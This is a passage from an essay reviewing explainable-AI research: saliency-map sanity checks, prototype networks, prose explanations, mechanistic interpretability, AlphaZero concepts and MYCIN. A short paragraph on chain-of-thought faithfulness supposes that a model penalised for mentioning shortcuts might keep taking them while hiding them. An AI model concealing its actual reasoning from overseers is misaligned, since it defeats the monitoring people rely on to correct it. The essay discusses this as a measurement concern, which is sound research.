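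Part of the inconsistency may come from differences in what people already know. Guo and colleagues, whose reanalysis of the hotel-review experiment showed gains from highlighted words, also reanalysed a study in which people judged whether a text was positive or negative. The explanations hardly improved these judgments and contained very little useful information that people didn't already have. Most readers can tell by themselves whether a text is favourable, so even a perfectly clear and faithful explanation could add almost nothing.

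This failure has a different cause from overload, and a better layout won't fix it. Guo and colleagues recommend first testing people on the task without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what those people lack. The two problems are still distinct in concept, but here too, what to extract depends on who will use it, as Calderon and Reichart also argue.

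## Computational tests: explanations that are clear but wrong about the model

In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the hotel-review experiment, random highlighting helped people nearly as much as a real attribution method did. Some researchers therefore check explanations against the model computationally instead of testing them on people.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers must test faithfulness and plausibility separately. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote for similar decisions will learn to write what people would write, and nothing in its training ties the text to the model's calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads such a text beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and mistakes it for the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may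 be the worst outcome in this case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

They also argue that better decisions by users are not evidence that an explanation is faithful. In their example, a system highlights random nouns and verbs when a language model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would follow the model more often when it was right. Their decisions would improve even though every highlight misrepresented what the model used.

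How, then, can anyone test faithfulness? Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the existing tests:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. An explanation that leads to different decisions from the model's is then unfaithful, which is the idea behind measuring fidelity.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation shouldn't change much when a small change to the input leaves the decision alone.
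- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Deleting the highlighted words should then change the decision.

None of these assumptions holds in general. If balances and inquiries always go together in the data, two credit models can agree on every applicant even though one uses balances and the other uses inquiries. The third assumption fails in Shanklin and colleagues' example, where credit history and card use count only in combination, so a SHAP-style ranking that divides responsibility correctly would fail a deletion test. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail such tests somewhere, because explanations simplify. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, instead of declaring it faithful or unfaithful.

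### Scrambling the weights

The best-known computational test concerns saliency maps, which are feature attributions that highlight the pixels in an image that supposedly mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took trained image classifiers and replaced their weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and redrew the map after each step. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same can't be describing it.

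"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also describes a test in which a network was trained to memorise shuffled image labels. The paper points out that if saliency maps stayed the same after the diagnoses on a set of CT scans were shuffled, they could not have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

The plain gradient, which measures how much the output would respond to a small change in each pixel, changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network and produces tidier maps, hardly changed when the weights did. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a photograph without using any model. With two other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised many layers, although the plus and minus signs of the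 scores no longer matched the originals. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have accepted one from a network that had learned nothing.

These results support the view that the two problems are conceptually separable, because they show that a picture can look like a good explanation and still contain almost no information about the model. But later work has weakened the conclusions about particular methods.

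*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that some of the failures came from the choice of images. In standard images of handwritten digits, the digit is the only object, so even an untrained network may respond mostly to the digit. The maps for the trained and untrained networks would then look alike because both were correct. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks that avoid this problem. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group, in this case the espresso. A correct map for that network should highlight only the espresso. Guided backpropagation passed the test because it did this for the trained network and highlighted both halves for the other networks.

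The test can also reward useless maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise scores close to the best possible result under a common measure of image similarity, because one patch of noise has no correlation with the next. They also explain why a good map should keep some of its structure after randomization. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers can't make the lake affect the output, whatever their weights. In a test that blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient, the reverse of the 2018 ranking. So did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network. Several of Binder's co-authors helped invent LRP, which does poorly under randomization,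 but this doesn't affect the proof about noise.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that conclusions from sanity checks on images did not directly transfer to text. They also found that when a method multiplies its scores by the input, the input's pattern appears in the map, which makes maps look alike whatever the model's weights are.

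*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomization tests necessary but not sufficient, though they are necessary only for tasks where trained and untrained networks ought to produce different maps. Some developers of standards still expect the test to show more than it can. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanation features, uses it to measure fidelity and treats a changed map as a sign that the explanation is tied to the model's internal mechanisms, although random noise would also change.

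### Networks that are supposed to show their reasons

One response to unreliable maps is to build a network that produces its own explanations. Rudin helped design ProtoPNet, which classifies a photograph of a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. The user sees a patch of the new photograph next to a patch from a training photograph and is told that the two look alike.

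The comparison takes place between lists of numbers. An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a coarse grid, with one list for each cell. The model has also learned a set of prototypes, which are lists of the same length. If *d* is the distance between a cell and a prototype, their similarity is

similarity = log((*d* + 1) ÷ (*d* + ε)),

where ε is a small constant. With ε at 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2 and a cell at distance 1 scores only 0.7. The model keeps each prototype's best score anywhere in the grid and adds up the weighted scores for each species. At the end of training, it replaces every prototype with the nearest cell from a real training photograph, so that there is something to show people.

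Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, found cases where the network rated two image patches as similar but a person would not, and vice versa. They altered part of a photograph with noise too faint for people to notice, and the network then matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received. The network still named the species correctly, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the mismatch.

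In their other experiment, which needed no deliberate attack, they compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as could happen if the pictures came from different sources. After training, compressed test photographs of those species matched the prototypes well. Uncompressed versions scored much lower, though people could hardly tell the two apart. The network was partly recognising traces of compression, while the display showed a patch of bird. Hoffmann and colleagues present both experiments as reasons for caution, and don't dispute that prototypes are often useful. They worry more about medical images, where a doctor might not notice an absurd match.

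The position of the patch can be wrong too. ProtoPNet and a related model, ProtoTree, enlarge the coarse grid to the size of the photograph and crop the area around the best-scoring cell. But the numbers in one cell can depend on the whole photograph. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) changed only pixels outside the cropped area, choosing the most damaging changes. ProtoPNet's best match score fell by 23.7% on average, and its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%.

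In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues deleted the pixels that each visualisation method marked as most important, up to 2% of the photograph, and measured how far the similarity fell. On their scale, 200 means that deletion had no effect. ProtoTree's own method scored 196 for its bird prototypes. A method that traces the similarity score back through the network scored 153, so the pixels it marked mattered more.

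The choice of display changed what the model appeared to be doing. With ProtoTree's standard display, 51.9% of the patches from test photographs seemed to show mainly background, such as branches, compared with 0.5% with the more faithful display. An engineer relying on the standard pictures might have tried to fix a bias that the model hardly had. Overlap with the bird doesn't prove that a display is faithful, since a program that always highlighted the bird would have scored even better, but the deletion test doesn't have this weakness.

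These two studies support different answers on whether the problems are separable in design. Xu-Darme and colleagues corrected the pictures without changing the finished model. Sacha and colleagues retrained the model on partly masked photographs and penalised it when hiding everything outside the box changed the match. This reduced the average fall in ProtoPNet's match from 23.7% to 1.7%, at 76.5% accuracy. With ProtoTree, too strong a penalty cut accuracy from 82.5% to 72.4%, though a milder one did not reduce it. A better display can show which parts of an image the network uses, but making it use only one small area requires changing the network.

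Even a correctly placed patch doesn't show what the network found similar about it. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype models, notes that it might be the colour or the shape. Another model can supply a caption, such as one about a bird's head with orange and blue colouring, but the caption describes what that other model detects in the patch. *ProtoMask* (2025) reports that all the recent prototype models its authors knew of relied on simple post hoc methods to draw their patches. These networks, designed to avoid post hoc explanation, therefore depend on it for the patches people look at. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody has tested it. The seven-line credit rule passes such a test easily, because the bank would print the same rule that the model computes.

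### Turning scores into prose

A simple way to divide the work is to have an attribution method produce the scores and a language model write them up for the reader, as in XAIstories and Explingo. If this works, engineers can leave the wording until the end.

An explanation written from scores can go wrong because the prose doesn't match the scores, or because the scores don't answer the reader's question about the model. The refused homeowner's case is an example of the second problem. The external risk estimate had a contribution of −0.2, so a language model could correctly write that it "counted slightly in your favour". But raising the estimate from 74 to 79 would have got the applicant the loan, and an applicant who read that sentence would be unlikely to try to raise it. A writer who sees only the scores can't fix this, because a presentation is limited in what it can add to the findings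 it is made from.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes a method for testing explanations against the model. A language model drafts an explanation, splits it into claims, and predicts what the explained model should do if each claim is true. It then compares these predictions with what the explained model does when its inputs change. Under the method's instructions, attribution scores alone are not enough to support a claim about causes. In the homeowner's case, the claim "the recent inquiry led to the refusal" implies that an older inquiry would have changed the decision. Rerunning the rule with an inquiry more than a month old gives 2 points and an approval, so the claim passes the test.

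A computational test of an explanation is useful only if the explanation could fail it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this requirement to explanations in words, and adds that the system writing them must not have been able to adapt to the test during training. Otherwise the system may learn to write explanations that pass even if they are wrong about the model.

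Many language models also write out their own reasoning before they answer, so that one system produces both the answer and the account. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) tests this text by making the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step at a time. Its graded score is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer:

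faithfulness = steps that change the answer ÷ all steps.

If removing the knowledge behind a step changes the answer for two of five steps, the score is 0.4. The measure may undervalue honest reasoning that includes a backup argument, since the model could lose either argument and still reach the same answer.

Training could also change how accurately a model's written reasoning describes its actual process. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, it might take fewer shortcuts, or it might take just as many without mentioning them. The text would look equally improved in both cases, so someone would have to check what the model did to tell them apart.

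### A preferred explanation of unknown accuracy

Researchers can measure how much people like a prose explanation more easily than whether it is true. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of explaining why a program had judged a product review to be fake or genuine. They first interviewed ten people, who described spotting fakes by looking for cues such as personal detail, a coherent story and believable emotion. The researchers put these cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which classified each review and explained the verdict in those terms. A further step adapted the wording for online shoppers without referring back to the review.

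One review praised a toy as a Christmas present for the writer's daughter and later as a birthday present for a son. ChatGPT's explanation described this as a contradiction, as if someone had combined two reviews, and also listed repetitive praise and awkward grammar. The alternative explanation was the review with words highlighted by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

The researchers showed 166 people both explanations for each of six reviews and asked them to rate which was better, from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (prose much better). The effect size is the average rating divided by the spread of the ratings, and values above 0.8 conventionally count as large.

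| Scale | Average preference for prose | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The preference is real, but the six scales are not independent findings. Answers about satisfaction and understanding had a correlation of 0.99 after correction for measurement error, so people were probably giving a general impression. Naveed and colleagues also didn't test comprehension with questions that had right answers. ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so the researchers couldn't test whether its explanations would persuade people to accept a mistake, as the chats in He and colleagues' loan experiment may have done.

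They also did not measure faithfulness. They wrote their instructions to ChatGPT to mirror how people reason about reviews, and explicitly not the classifier's internal logic. In one question, they nevertheless asked participants which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent, which participants could judge only by how the explanations looked. The highlights came from a different classifier, so the comparison varied both the model and the presentation.

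Naveed and colleagues describe their method as separating what to explain from how to explain it. This resembles Dhurandhar's two stages, but they choose the "what" from concepts that users find meaningful rather than extracting it from a model. Both steps therefore belong to communicating the result. The study shows that communication can be done in stages, but it does not address whether opening the model can be a separate, earlier stage.

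Naveed and colleagues describe this difficulty as a dilemma. An explanation may be faithful to the model but mean nothing to users, or it may make sense to users with no assurance that it describes the model. In open comments, people seemed to want both, reading an explanation as an account of the review and of how the AI had judged it. Naveed and colleagues therefore recommend testing an explanation against both the model and the evidence in the case.

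That recommendation is better supported than the dilemma. They assume that the highlighting was faithful, but they didn't test that either, and LRP does well on some computational tests and badly on others. Some explanations also avoid the dilemma because they are both easy to understand and true of the model. For example, the bank can tell the homeowner that bringing card balances down to 37% of the limit would have changed the decision. The dilemma is most serious when a model relies on patterns that people have no concepts for.

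### Does an explanation have to be exact?

Philosophers who defend post hoc explanation reply that critics ask for too much. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) answers what he calls the rationalization objection, which holds that methods such as LIME only make up reasons, because they fit a second model that works differently from the original and sometimes disagrees with it. He replies that scientific models also misrepresent their subjects. A physicist may ignore friction and still explain why a ball rolls as it does. If LIME's simple model is an idealization of this kind, people can learn from it even though it doesn't match the original perfectly or reproduce its calculation.

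Páez makes a similar comparison, and he and Fleisher are right that an explanation can be useful without being exact. But physicists know roughly what they have left out and when it matters, and a loan officer using LIME usually doesn't. If a map stays the same when someone scrambles the model's weights, on a task where it should change, it contains no information about what the model has learned and so can't be a simplification of it. Computational tests are still needed to find out whether a given explanation's inaccuracy is acceptable.

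Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, rely more on evidence that explanations help people. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions in chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the black box's predictions alone. With the maps, the radiologists were also more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. Another study, by Wang and Yin, found that post hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input.

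A patient might reasonably care more about the 4.7 points than about whether the maps were faithful. But people would follow and overrule Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights nouns and punctuation marks, in the same pattern. Wang and Yin's result is better evidence that people learned something about the model, since a made-up explanation would rarely help anyone predict what the model does.

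Hatherley and colleagues also reject the idea that the black box problem is one problem with one solution. A doctor may be able to justify relying on a system by its record of accuracy, the data behind it and its known weaknesses, without opening it. This supports the view that the two problems are separable in concept, although it concerns justifying the use of an output more than explaining the output. They add that doctors' own explanations often don't match how they reached a judgment, and patients rely on them anyway. The builders of some expert systems did something similar by reconstructing a justification separately from the program's reasoning.

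Their own discussion includes an example that shows the limits of this defence. A manager turns down a proposal to improve an organisation's computer systems, saying that there is no money. That is true, so the justification is sound, but the manager's real motive is fear of losing influence. Someone who then finds the money will still be turned down. A refused borrower who acts on a sensible reason that the model never used is in the same position.

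## Neural networks: extracting a mechanism, then describing and teaching it

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside neural networks and try to recover the procedures the networks have learned. They usually find a part of the network before working out what it means, so their work tests the two-stage plan in practice.

Describing and teaching an extracted mechanism can be hard because networks don't always solve problems as people do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12, but the network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

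Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps. Researchers split the network into parts, describe what each part does, and check the descriptions. If a check fails, they revise either the description or the split, so the people who split the network need to stay involved during the later steps.

The obvious parts are neurons, the network's simple units, each of which outputs a number called its activation. But many neurons activate for several things that seem unrelated. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across many neurons. This works if only a few concepts are active at once. To recover the patterns, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. In a typical version, it minimises

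reconstruction error + λ × total activity of the patterns,

where λ sets how strongly to favour using few patterns.

The second term already depends on an assumption about readers, that they will find a few active patterns easier to understand than many. Dhurandhar complained about this kind of proxy, and Sharkey and colleagues think it fails when taken too far. In the extreme, an autoencoder could keep a separate pattern for every piece of data, which would be very sparse but explain nothing. The rewriting also loses information. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction from 16 million patterns, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

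The patterns an autoencoder extracts from a network also depend on its training data. Autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked a good pattern for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had one. A team that extracts patterns before anyone has asked about refusals may therefore have nothing useful about them to pass on, which counts against the two problems being separable in design.

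### Scoring a description

To describe part of a network, researchers often collect the inputs that activate it most and ask a person or a language model what those inputs have in common. Sharkey and colleagues warn that this often produces a plausible answer even for an arbitrary combination of neurons. When people interpreted the language model BERT this way, they gave the same combination of neurons very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

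One check is to see whether the description predicts the part's activations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, compare real activations with ones simulated from automatically written descriptions. One of their neurons is mainly associated with Colorado and, rarely, with "tornado". Suppose that a language model reads a description of such a neuron and guesses its activation at each word, from 0 to 10. These figures are invented:

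| Word | Real activation | Guess from "Colorado" | Guess from "Colorado or tornadoes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Boulder | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| tornado | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| river | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A common score for a description is the correlation between the neuron's real and guessed activations. The first description scores 0.85 and the second 0.99. But if the text never mentioned a tornado, the first would also score 0.99. A description can therefore score highly while missing a rare use of the neuron, and an auditor may care most about the rare uses.

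The procedure also doesn't require a person to understand the description. A list of 500 conditions might predict the activations better than a short phrase, and a language model could apply it easily. The score therefore measures how faithful the description is, and someone still has to test whether people can use it.

Even a faithful description of when a neuron activates may leave out what the neuron does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, describe a neuron in a Llama language model that pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. The neuron's inputs mix hacking with the Bible, but its output is the same name. Shone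 and Dunlap therefore look at what neurons add to the output, and they test their interpretations by switching neurons off.

### Training a network to be readable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the splitting easier by changing the network itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

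Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of parts, that could still do the task with every other part frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The entire circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, and works like this:

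1. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark.
3. It copies the second signal from there to the end of the text, where the sign determines which mark the model writes.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model fail, and it did. Long lists also caused dense models of similar ability to fail. This is good evidence of comprehension, because the researchers used the description to predict a mistake they hadn't yet seen.

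Interpreting the circuits was still separate work from extracting them. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and each took roughly a day of one researcher's time. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts. The researchers acknowledge that a circuit's size is only a proxy for how well people understand it, and they were the only people who read the circuits.

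Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. At a given size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, though the researchers found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

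This is a clear case of building comprehension into the model, and it counts against separability in design. The dense and sparse models predicted code equally well, so a team that compared only their accuracy and running costs would pick the dense one and end up with circuits 16 times larger. At a smaller scale, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) similarly finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

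Gao and colleagues also tried to get some of the benefit for a dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. If this works for larger models, developers could build the capable model first and a readable counterpart later. So far, they have shown it for two simple tasks in a four-layer model, with a weaker effect in the second task.

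### Are ordinary neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the assumption that dense networks are tangled. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* returns to a famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model. The neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to cat faces and car fronts.

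He attributes much of the remaining confusion in InceptionV1 to its architecture and to weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. With later improvements to the architecture, and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Developers made these improvements to help deep networks learn, and readability was a side effect. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

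This supports separability in design. If ordinary training produces readable parts, developers can optimise a model for its task and interpret it later, without the trade-off Gao and colleagues accepted.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, but other researchers have found evidence for parts of it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the patterns from sparse autoencoders. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, which seems too harsh where individual neurons are concerned.

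Potts's other complaint, that the essay doesn't make the underlying problems easier, is stronger. People who know what each neuron does may still not know how thousands of them work together, as with Merry and colleagues' regression on 10,000 features. Tigges and colleagues found that one model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9% when they kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected components. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the increase within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each word or word fragment grew about twentyfold. Anyone following a larger model's reasoning would therefore have more neurons to examine, even if each had a clear meaning.

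The neuron findings are also compatible with the results on sparse circuits, because a dense network can consist mostly of understandable neurons and still use far more of them for a task than a sparse one. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, another critic whom *Media Monitor* cites, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

Some researchers no longer aim mainly for a complete account. Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on breaking networks into parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on immediate safety problems, such as finding out why a model misbehaved and explaining the causes clearly to the public. Work like this starts with somebody's question and extracts what is needed to answer it, much as Calderon and Reichart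 recommend.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

The fullest attempt to extract ideas from a network and teach them to people concerns AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind. It learned by playing against itself, without human games, and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's network for ideas that people didn't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

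They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a vector, a list of weights on the network's neurons. To find candidates, they used the fact that AlphaZero looks ahead through many possible continuations before it moves. They compared the continuation it preferred with ones it judged worse. If a concept motivates the preferred plan, it should be more present at each step of that plan. For each candidate, they therefore looked for the vector *v* with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs, such that

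*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*,

where *z*⁺ are the activations in the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ those in the worse one. (For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed.) In practice the difference must exceed some margin, since otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition.

Suppose there are only three neurons. At the first step, their activations are 3, 1 and 2 in the preferred continuation and 1, 1 and 4 in the worse one. At the second step, they are 4, 1 and 3 in the preferred continuation and 2, 1 and 2 in the worse one. Only the first neuron is more active in the preferred continuation at both steps. If the same margin is required at each step, the vector with the smallest total weight puts all its weight on that neuron. Minimising the total weight tends to leave most entries at zero, which is how Schut and colleagues try to keep irrelevant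 information out of the concept.

Most vectors found in this way are of little use, so Schut and colleagues filtered them for teachability and novelty. To test teachability, they used positions that exemplified a concept to teach it to another AI agent that lacked it, then measured whether the agent got better at similar positions. To test novelty, they used 17,184 positions to compare the network's activations on AlphaZero's games with those on games between human grandmasters. In two late layers, AlphaZero's games produced activations that varied in more independent directions. They kept the concepts that contained information found only in AlphaZero's games.

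The first filter was much stricter than the novelty filter. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) report in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, that it removed 97.6% of the candidates and that the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest. At those rates, about 24 of 1,000 candidates would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. Passing the novelty filter shows that an idea is missing from a sample of human games, which is slightly weaker than showing that no grandmaster knows it.

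In one of the resulting positions, White is attacking a weakened king, and most players would continue by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues say that the concept is roughly manoeuvring across the whole board, and that such concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying.

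They therefore taught by example. The grandmasters first tried to solve positions on their own, then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, and then tried new positions. The grandmasters' choices matched AlphaZero's more often after the teaching than before. Their comments also suggested they understood and appreciated its plans, which often combined familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles of human chess.

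The study was small and compared the grandmasters only with their own earlier performance, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from learning what kind of surprising move to expect. World champions are also unusually good at seeing what several positions have in common, and most other audiences would probably have needed the ideas described in words.

The teachability filter mainly checks the extraction rather than the communication of the result, despite its name, because its learner was a machine. It shows that a vector contains information another agent can use to play better, which helps to separate real concepts from accidents of the search. The agent's success is weak evidence that people could learn the same concepts, since people have different habits and far fewer chances to practise. Schut and colleagues also caution that teaching a network may differ from teaching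 a person.

Still, the filter builds a rough estimate of what people can learn into the first stage. By Xu and colleagues' measure, the amount of usable information depends on who is trying to use it, and here a machine stands in for the eventual human user. The researchers could therefore discard most candidate concepts without consulting grandmasters. But the filter may have discarded concepts that a person could have learned, or kept some that only a machine could. Checking this would require teaching people some of the rejected concepts as well. The study supports separability in design to the extent that the researchers settled the concepts before the grandmasters saw them, but the selection already involved teaching the concepts to a machine.

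### Concepts that people have no words for

Been Kim, one of the researchers on the AlphaZero study, has since argued that the shortage of words is a general problem. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. On this view, some concepts belong only to people, some only to machines, and even those that seem shared may turn out to differ. The paper gives the example of a neuron that OpenAI researchers found in 2017, whose activation indicated fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it the "sentiment neuron" encourages people to assume that it tracks what they mean by sentiment, when what it tracks probably differs in systematic ways.

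Evidence from another chess network fits their premise. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper layers that drive its stronger play. The result leaves open whether people could learn whatever replaces those concepts.

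Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words. A useful word must apply in many situations, be specific enough to be informative, and have a meaning the learner can grasp. Researchers pick out parts of a network without regard to what people can learn, so those parts may not meet the last requirement. Even a complete map of the parts might not help much. Biologists have mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand how it works.

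One experiment added a new word to the vocabulary of Google's language model Gemma to show how such a word might work. Only the numbers that represent the word were trained, and the rest of the model was left unchanged. Gemma wrote and scored several responses to each of many requests, and training on the contrast between the best and the worst gave the word its meaning. Gemma gave its own responses an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when asked for extremely "good" ones in this new sense, and 3.2 when asked for extremely "not good" ones. When the request was for a tiramisu recipe, the "not good" response was a refusal to help with anything hazardous.

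The example suggests that Gemma's criteria for a good response differ from a cook's, but the gap in scores is small. The experiment tested whether Gemma could use the word, but not whether people could. Someone who learns to type a new word into a prompt may gain control over the model without understanding what the word means.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to use a longer description made of existing words instead of a new word, but argue that this would be cumbersome. Without the word "house", people could still describe a house, but they would find it much harder to talk about houseboats and courthouses. This is a good reason for researchers to name a concept they will use every day, though an auditor who needs it once can probably manage with a paragraph describing it.

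If they are right, the first team can't just hand the second a list of parts to put into plain language. Some parts will have no plain-language equivalent, as Dhurandhar foresaw when he noted that the variables in a complete causal graph might be meaningless to people. The second team would then need examples, as the grandmasters did, and access to the model to produce more. They might also have to ask for different parts, because a slightly less exact concept that the audience can understand could be more useful than the one the first team found.

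## Expert systems: readable rules that people could not understand

People who write a program's rules don't need to invent words for its concepts. In the 1970s, researchers built expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists. They expected other people to be able to learn from these rules. One of the most closely studied expert systems is MYCIN, a Stanford program that worked out the likely causes of serious infections and recommended drugs. Its roughly 400 rules used ordinary medical terms, and the program could print them in English. Because the rules were already open to inspection, if people couldn't understand the program, the cause was something other than a lack of access to its rules.

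### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to settle. To identify a bacterium, it looked up the rules that could identify one and checked their conditions. Each condition raised a smaller question, which MYCIN tried to settle with other rules or by asking the doctor. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the program recorded these steps as a tree of goals. If the doctor typed WHY instead of answering a question, MYCIN printed the goal one level up and the rule that needed the answer. If the doctor typed HOW, MYCIN looked down the tree and listed the rules or the doctor's own answers that had settled a point.

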